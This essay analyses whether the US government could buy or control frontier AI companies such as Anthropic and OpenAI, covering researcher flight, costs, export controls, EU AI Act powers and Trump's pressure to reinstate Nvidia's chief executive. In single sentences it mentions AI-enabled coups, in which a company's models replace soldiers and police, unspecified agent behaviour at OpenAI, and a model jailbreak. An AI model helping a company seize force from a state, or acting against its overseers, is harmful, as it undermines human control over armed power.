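The government could not make Anthropic's researchers stay, and it would need them more than anything else it had bought. Much of what they know is not written down. Companies have no reliable recipe for a better model, according to jhallard, and researchers often make decisions about a training run by instinct and under time pressure. Many of the best researchers are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

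The damage might be hard to see at first. In the essay's imagined takeover, people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Then three or four important researchers leave within a month, and the teams have to reorganise, which slows everyone else down. Meta's experience suggests that a good research team is hard to assemble. It offered researchers from other companies tens of millions of dollars each and, in jhallard's judgement, still did not catch up with the leaders.

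OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but it reinstated him within days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The threat was easy to make because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If the government took over all the leading American companies at once, researchers would have fewer places to go, though some could move abroad.

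Secrecy rules would remove other researchers. Normally only US citizens can get a security clearance, so if the government classified the work, foreign researchers would need special permission to continue. Clearance is also slow, as Anthropic knew from getting one for its facilities. The government could make exceptions for foreign researchers or speed up their visas, but they might prefer to work elsewhere if their right to live in the country depended on an official's goodwill.

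Staff may have less bargaining power in future, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. jhallard contrasts a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated work. Officials know how to put pressure on 15 executives, so jhallard suggests that waiting may be the government's best way to gain control without ruining the company.

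### Customers and the next model

Mint reports in *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and that the US government provided less than 1 percent of its revenue. Some companies, especially foreign ones, might not want to send their code and legal documents to a business owned by the US government, and they could buy similar products from OpenAI and Google.

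Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in October. If it lost the customers who account for a third of those sales, it would take in $54 billion a year, which is $16 billion less than the computing bill due within 12 months. The government could make up the difference, but Congress would then be funding the company every year.

The next training run would depend on all of this going well. The old model would keep answering questions in the meantime, so a takeover could look successful for months after it had started to fail. Early in 2026, jhallard thought American companies were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A seven-month delay would erase that lead if it affected every American company, but if it affected only the company taken over, the lead would pass to its American competitors and the government would own a company that was no longer at the frontier.

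These problems matter much less if the government wants to stop dangerous work, because it does not need motivated researchers to keep a data centre switched off. Departing staff could restart the work elsewhere, so the government would also have to restrict other companies, but it could do that through regulation without buying them.

### Laboratories that contractors run

The US government already owns advanced laboratories without managing them day to day. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, from 1943 to 2006. The scientists there work for the contractor, so they are not limited to civil-service pay.

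In 2024, the technology news site OODA Loop described a proposal to apply this arrangement to AI, with the government owning the infrastructure and private firms operating it. The site objected that this would stifle experimentation. Los Alamos shows that a government can own a lab that does difficult research for decades, but unlike an AI company, Los Alamos has one main customer for its weapons work and no competitors releasing better products every few months.

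If the government bought Anthropic and hired a contractor to run it, the best choice would be the people who run it now. The government would then have paid more than $1 trillion for a company with the same managers. It could get much of the same work, and a say in how it was done, by giving Anthropic a large contract instead.

### Buying a company that has failed

Schneier and Sanders's proposal covers OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors give up on them. They argue that frontier models have just months to earn back their cost and compete with free models that are nearly as good, so the companies could be useful to the public but unprofitable. Congress could turn their research teams into something like national laboratories, and local or regional bodies could run the data centres as they run water and electricity services. The models could then be open to public inspection, free of advertising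 and trained on properly licensed data.

Their plan for staff has a weakness. They value the companies for their talented scientists but want to pay those scientists on civil-service scales, which mostly stop at just under $200,000 a year. They accept that some would leave. Few employers would be offering more if every AI company had collapsed, but Google could hire OpenAI's best people if only OpenAI had collapsed.

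Financial failure would make a takeover much cheaper. If Anthropic's shares lost 90 percent of their December value, the company would cost $163 billion, or about 2 percent of annual federal spending. In bankruptcy, Anthropic could also reject many of its computing contracts, leaving suppliers to claim what they could from its remaining assets. The government might not have to seize anything, because owners who faced losing everything would probably accept the government's terms, as AIG's owners did in 2008.

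The politics would also be easier. Anthropic's suppliers and lenders would ask for a rescue instead of fighting one, and members of Congress could say they were protecting the economy. In jhallard's scenario, the government guarantees the company's loans and computing contracts and gets seats on its board in return. Voters would still dislike a rescue, much as Ackerman's readers disliked his column when they read it as a call to bail out the companies.

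A government would have to take a successful company from people who wanted to keep it, at a very high price, while its products were working. Officials would have less reason to want a failed company. If free models had destroyed Anthropic's business, for example, the government could use those models too. A rescue makes most sense if investors panic while the company's technology is still the best available.

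A government would probably have to cover larger losses at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, a new owner would have to find more than $43 billion a year. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million. Neither company was close to collapse, since OpenAI had just raised $15 billion, half of what it first wanted, and Anthropic had raised $107 billion.

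### Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes every form of government ownership, including small stakes. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI designs will work, so many companies need to be free to try them and fail. He also argues that if the government owned a company, officials would choose among designs and products for political reasons and protect the company from newcomers. He cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found political interference makes state-owned companies less efficient and leaves them open to patronage. Bloomberg, in *Government AI is a terrible idea*, adds that managers would choose politically safe projects and that taxpayers would have to pay when the company got into trouble.

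One reply is that a government can run its own AI service without taking over a private company. A position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Lockwood summarises in online notes, calls for publicly owned computing and models and for utility-style regulation. Private companies could keep experimenting alongside the public service. This would answer much of the complaint about competition, as long as officials did not favour their own product. The proposal is also an argument against nationalising existing companies.

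Supporters of ownership can also argue that politics already affects private AI companies. The US government blacklisted Anthropic and withdrew its models without owning any of the company. But a government that owned an AI company would have more ways to interfere, and could do so without a public order that the company could challenge in court.

Thierer is most persuasive about speech. Millions of people ask AI models about politics, and he fears that officials who owned a model would influence its answers. A private company can argue in court that the First Amendment protects its choices about what its model says, as Anthropic's supporters have done, but a government-owned company could hardly bring that case against the government. Congress could give the company an independent board, as it has for public broadcasting, though a president with a friendly Congress could weaken that protection.

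The strength of his efficiency objection depends on what the takeover is for. It is strong if the government wants the best models in the world, but it will not persuade someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

### Why indirect control is more likely

These problems make indirect control much more likely than ownership as long as the leading companies are solvent and depend on their researchers. A government can restrict exports with one letter and without paying compensation, and the company still pays its own staff and computing bills. Officials can use contracts or conditions on selling models to get most of what they have wanted so far, including early access and tests of safeguards.

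Indirect control also has drawbacks. In jhallard's scenario, confrontations with the government alone frighten investors and start a company's decline. That has not happened to Anthropic, whose value rose in 2026 despite its disputes with Washington. So far, officials have put heavy pressure on an AI company without destroying what made it worth controlling.

The case for government ownership would be stronger if a company ran out of money, or if AI systems did so much of the research that its staff no longer mattered. A war could also persuade Congress to accept the expense. Even then, the government could treat an AI company as it treated the railways in 1917, paying the owners for the use of their business without taking their shares.

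## Do states already hold final authority over AI companies?

A government can control an AI company through letters, contracts and conditions only if the company expects to lose an open conflict with it. Many people think the company would lose. They think the state already has final authority over AI companies, so fears that the companies will become too powerful for it to control are mistaken. Some also conclude that governments need no new powers over AI, let alone ownership of the companies.

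### Law, force and location

The argument that states already hold final authority starts with the law that AI companies depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI exist under Delaware corporate law, and courts enforce their contracts and property claims. Legislatures can change most of these rules. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to reorganise so that it could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the plan go ahead after the company accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model.

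States also have force. In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Private people may use force only where the state permits it. A guard at a data centre can throw out a trespasser but cannot lawfully keep out police with a warrant. The East India Company had an army because the Crown let it raise one, and Parliament eventually took that army away.

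Weber defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force, but his definition does not guarantee that a particular state will keep that monopoly. The monopoly lasts only while soldiers and police officers obey. If machines running a company's models did their work, a scenario described in the 2025 warnings about AI-enabled coups, the state could lose its monopoly.

A company can copy a model to another continent in hours, but running it takes chips, a building and a lot of electricity. A government can also cut off the electricity on its own territory, and one that controls the supply of chips can restrict AI far beyond its borders. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report, describes an American rule of November 16, 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that might supply a lot of computing to companies from restricted countries. It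 also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### Bremmer and Walt

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2021 that big technology companies were starting to rival states. In a passage reproduced by The Living Library, he wrote that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Twitter had taken control of parts of society, the economy and national security that had long belonged to the state. He pointed to social media companies' removal of President Trump from their platforms after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. GZERO Media's *State of the World with Ian Bremmer* goes further, claiming that technology companies have "final authority in a digital world".

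Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied that November in Foreign Policy that "the smart money would be on states". Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces part of his case. He pointed out that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because national and ethnic groups want the security and autonomy that only self-government can give them. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* argues more simply that governments can limit or break up technology companies, but companies cannot do the same to governments.

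Later events mostly support Walt. Meta suspended Trump from Facebook when he was about to leave office. He sued, and the company agreed to pay $25 million in January 2025, days after he returned to power.

Bremmer also changed his emphasis. His 2021 essay described three possible futures, in which companies displaced governments, states reasserted control during a technological cold war, or state dominance gave way to an order led by companies. In 2025 he wrote a sequel about the "frightening fusion" of technological and state power, which he discusses in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. When a company's interests have merged with the government's, the company doesn't need to defeat it.

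Both men are partly right about AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI make thousands of decisions about what their models will do, and officials review hardly any of them. So in ordinary times the companies write most of the rules, as Bremmer's argument suggests. But when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5 in June, one letter was enough to make the model unavailable to everyone.

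### What follows from it

It is fair to say that the state's authority prevents the AI companies of 2026 from becoming its rivals. They can sue, lobby and turn down contracts, but only within a legal system that the state runs. A company might become a rival if an army or a police force came to depend on its models and had no replacement.

Even if governments already hold final authority over AI companies, they may still need new controls. A city can close a restaurant that poisons its customers, but it still employs hygiene inspectors to find out which kitchens are dirty.

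Nor does final authority make government intervention unlikely. Sometimes officials can get what they want with a threat. Let *c* be the cost to a company of doing what officials ask, *L* the loss if they act against it, and *p* the chance that they act and the courts let them. The company saves money by complying if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose officials ask Tarnwell, the invented AI company, to delay a release by a month, which would cost it $200 million. An order taking the model off the market would cost it $2 billion. If Tarnwell thinks refusing would bring a 20 percent chance of such an order, its expected loss from refusing is $400 million, so it agrees to the delay. Officials have controlled the release without issuing an order, and anyone counting orders would miss it. OpenAI may have made a similar calculation when it held back GPT-5.6 that same month.

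Now suppose a court rules that orders of this kind are probably unlawful. Tarnwell reduces its estimate to 5 percent, which cuts the expected loss to $100 million, and refuses the order. The government would then need a new law to get the delay. Its police and prisons would not help, because Tarnwell would have broken no law.

Existing authority can also make intervention easy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick needed no new statute, money or troops to withdraw two models in June. He would have been very unlikely to ask Congress for $1 trillion to buy a company over one jailbreak. If states already have final authority, governments are therefore likely to intervene often in small ways and rarely buy whole companies.

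### The last word in the disputes of 2026

The US government was most effective when it wanted to stop something, at least if the product was already on sale. Its export controls took Fable 5 offline, and no court intervened.

The federal government sees much less of what happens inside frontier AI companies than it could. Congress has the authority to require these companies to admit inspectors, and a company that then refused would be breaking the law. Because Congress has not done so, no federal official can yet compel an inspection, and officials mostly see what the companies agree to show them.

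The Pentagon tried to direct Anthropic and lost a supplier instead of getting new terms. Because the Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act, the dispute is poor evidence of what the government could have forced the company to do.

No one in Washington tried to run a frontier AI company, and a takeover would not have made its researchers stay. The government generally has more authority to stop a company from doing something than to make its staff do something well.

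### Ignorance, delay and dependence

Officials usually know less about a model than the company that built it. They can hire experts and demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for. Sometimes the company also lacks the information, as when OpenAI missed early signs of its agents' behaviour. The government heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud suppliers. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators", which would leave the state relying on some private companies to watch others.

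States may also use their final authority too late. Britain abolished the East India Company's rule 85 years after it first established firm oversight of the company. If a model helps someone release a virus, a government can still imprison an executive, but the virus will already be spreading. Officials can move fast, as they did with Fable 5, but that decision was a poor one. To decide both quickly and well, they would need tests and procedures that did not exist in June. The risk of acting too late therefore gives governments a reason to acquire new controls, even if nobody doubts their final authority.

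A government may also hesitate because it needs the companies. The Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials in a market economry rely on private businesses for jobs and growth, and voters punish officials when the economy does badly. A government can forbid a business to do something, but it generally cannot order the business to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business". Companies hold this position even without conspiring or lobbying, because they invest less when a rule makes investment less attractive, and politicians learn to avoid such rules.

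Lindblom's argument helps explain why the government found it easier to stop Anthropic from selling a model than to make it accept the Pentagon's terms. It also suggests that governments will become more cautious as AI companies account for more of a country's investment. Bremmer, quoted in Democracy Digest's *A ‘Technopolar Moment’?*, asked whether countries that clamp down on their biggest technology companies could still benefit from the next phase of the digital revolution.

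China's campaign against its technology companies from 2020 to 2022 partly contradicts Lindblom, because Beijing accepted huge losses in their value, and partly supports him, because it relented when the economy weakened. The Cairo Review notes that China's official aim of "safe, reliable, controllable" AI, especially for military use, reserves final authority to the state without requiring it to own the leading companies.

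Lindblom's argument also applies more strongly to an industry than to a single company. The Pentagon had other suppliers when it excluded Anthropic, but a government facing several companies acting together would have to be more careful.

No state can recall model weights once people have copied them. Governments could criminalise possession of the weights and limit the supply of chips. Those measures would work fairly well against a business serving millions of customers, because it needs large data centres. They would do much less against a small group, since a single server with eight high-end chips can run some large open models. After Bremmer and Walt's exchange, Khanna and Srinivasan argued in *The Rise of Web3* that the century belonged to the internet, not to states or traditional technology companies. That looks wrong for most of what AI companies do, but downloadable weights are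 closer than anything else in AI to being outside anyone's control.

The Cairo Review points out that when the US government restricts American models unpredictably, foreign customers have more reason to choose open models, particularly Chinese ones. American officials would then have final authority over a smaller share of the world's AI.

### Which state

The US government has powers over American AI companies that no other government has. When it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, users in Paris and Tokyo lost access, and their governments had no say in the decision.

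The European Union has the strongest powers of any foreign authority. Its AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them. It can:

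- demand documents and information from the developer
- evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, if necessary with access to the source code
- call on a company to reduce a serious risk
- call on a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market
- fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A 3 percent fine on Anthropic would be about $2.4 billion, based on the annual sales rate of $81 billion it had reached by October. A company could avoid later obligations by leaving the European market, but it would lose its customers there. The Commission therefore has considerable power to see what companies are selling and to stop sales in Europe. It also has some power to direct companies, because it can press them to make a model safer. It cannot make them build a particular model, give Europeans computing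 power or keep selling to them. The Act also excludes military uses and most research and testing on models that have not gone on the market, so it probably would not have covered the OpenAI research model in July.

Smaller countries can still restrict a foreign model. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company turned off ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and choices about their data and asking them to confirm their age. Those changes cost OpenAI little, but a company may withdraw a service if a government demands something expensive. Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring large platforms to pay news publishers, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there.

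A foreign government generally cannot direct an AI company because the company's managers, researchers and most important computers are outside its territory. It can fine a local subsidiary or block a website, but its police cannot enter an office in San Francisco.

| Power | United States, over its own companies | European Union, over American companies | Most other governments, over American companies |
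|---|---|---|---|
| See | Mostly voluntary tests, plus reports under state laws and subpoenas | Documents and evaluations of models on the European market | What companies publish or agree to share |
| Stop | Worldwide in practice, through export controls | Within the European market | Within their own borders |
| Direct | Possibly, under the Defense Production Act | Safety measures, if the company wants to stay in the market | Minor changes, if these cost less than leaving |
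| Run | Only with a new law | No | No |

Some countries have power over one part of the AI supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's best AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. The Taiwanese or Dutch government could slow AI companies everywhere by stopping exports, but doing so would badly hurt its own economy and would not let it choose what the companies built.

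Data centres abroad divide authority further. In November the US government agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Qatar's police could enter a data centre that held the chips, but the US government would decide whether Qatar could import more. An American company that used the data centre would have to consider both governments.

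### President, Congress or courts

A state can have final authority even when its officials disagree about who may use it. After the Fable 5 dispute, The Cairo Review still found it unclear who in the United States could decide whether to release, delay or restrict a frontier model.

The president usually moves first because he commands the departments and can act under existing laws. He can also do things Congress never considered. Earlier governments took stakes in companies mainly during wars or crises, and with lawmakers' approval. But the analyst Tad DeHaven told CBS News that the Trump administration had built up its holdings without congressional approval, in a process he called "completely improvised".

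Congress can overrule the president by passing a law, but he can veto it. Congress has more power over a takeover that requires money, because only it can appropriate the hundreds of billions of dollars that a frontier company would cost. Courts can overrule both, but only after someone sues, and they can disagree with each other. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, one court struck down a designation and another upheld a similar one.

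When Anthropic won in California, a judge restrained another part of the government. Someone who believes that states hold final authority can fairly count this as support, because the judge had the last word. But it also makes the argument much less useful for forecasting. Predicting whether a government will take control of a company requires knowing which officials want to, what law they can use, and who could stop them.

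### How Nvidia's chief executive got his job back

The government's most successful intervention in the management of a technology company in 2026 used no formal power. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, stepped down on November 12, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026). He had admitted an affair with a businesswoman whom some people suspected of being a Chinese spy, though the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her. When Huang offered to return the following week, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to reinstate him, but it did so after Trump pressed it.

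On Sunday, November 22, President Trump wrote that Jensen Huang's return as CEO would be best for Nvidia and for the country. Administration officials spent the weekend planning and gave Nvidia assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report, cites an unnamed source who said that Vice President JD Vance had presented Trump's case to the board.

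Nvidia's directors voted unanimously on Monday to reinstate Jensen Huang after what the company described as input from senior US officials, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC. The power to run a company includes choosing its chief executive, and the government apparently used that power without owning a share or issuing an order.

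Nvidia's directors also had other reasons to bring Huang back. The share price had fallen by almost half from its October peak of $239.24, and it rose more than 31 percent, to $165.05, on the day he returned. Current and former employees had joined investors in signing a petition for his return. Trump had an obvious interest in taking credit, so his account doesn't prove that he changed the result. But the directors had refused only days earlier, when most of these reasons already applied, so his intervention probably mattered.

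Trump said his administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns, an assurance that investors could not give. Nvidia needs export licences for many of its foreign sales, so having a chief executive whom Washington regarded as a security risk could have cost it a lot of money. Officials may not have needed to threaten to withhold licences, and nothing published shows that they did.

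The episode also fits Lindblom's argument. Nvidia's fall had contributed to one of the worst weeks for American shares since 2008, and Trump acknowledged that this had "probably" affected his thinking. The company's troubles had put him under pressure, which was partly why he pressed the board. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, said Nvidia had become "too big to fail". Trump also owned Nvidia shares, which gave him another reason to care about the price.

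Informal influence has limits. Intel's chief executive kept his job in 2025 after Trump called for him to resign. Other parts of the state also continued to pursue the Nvidia affair. Three House committees still planned to question Huang, and prosecutors were investigating possible breaches of export controls at Megaspeed, the Singapore company where the businesswoman had been an executive.

Informal pressure is harder to challenge in court than an order. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce businesses in order to suppress someone else's speech. But Nvidia's directors said they had acted in the company's interests, and the company had no order to contest. The Nvidia episode shows that a president can influence who runs one of the world's most valuable companies, but it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI or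 Anthropic because Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models.

### The reported list of national champions

Governments can also gain influence over companies by doing them favours. On November 15 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The aim was to help them expand abroad and compete with Chinese companies. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

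In a related programme, the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies on November 16 to sell complete packages of American chips, models, security tools and applications to foreign buyers. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies lead the groups and that selection brings government support but not an export contract. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that this support includes faster reviews of export licences, help with foreign buyers and priority referrals for federal financing. The commerce secretary makes the final choice, according to a July statement by the International Trade Administration (2026).

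The department announced its new licensing rule for overseas data centres on the same day. When a government requires more licences and offers faster licensing to its chosen companies, those companies have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A company that refused an official's request could lose its place in the queue without receiving an order it could challenge in court. But officials who publicly back a company have something to lose if it fails, so the company gains influence too.

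If the report is accurate, the administration was preparing to promote Anthropic abroad while the Pentagon was still excluding it as a supply-chain risk. The two policies are compatible, since one concerns foreign sales and the other military purchases, but it would be strange for a government to recommend a supplier to its allies when its own armed forces must avoid it.

Government backing does not guarantee lasting protection either. In 2017 China's science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI projects. Less than four years later, regulators gave Alibaba a record fine.
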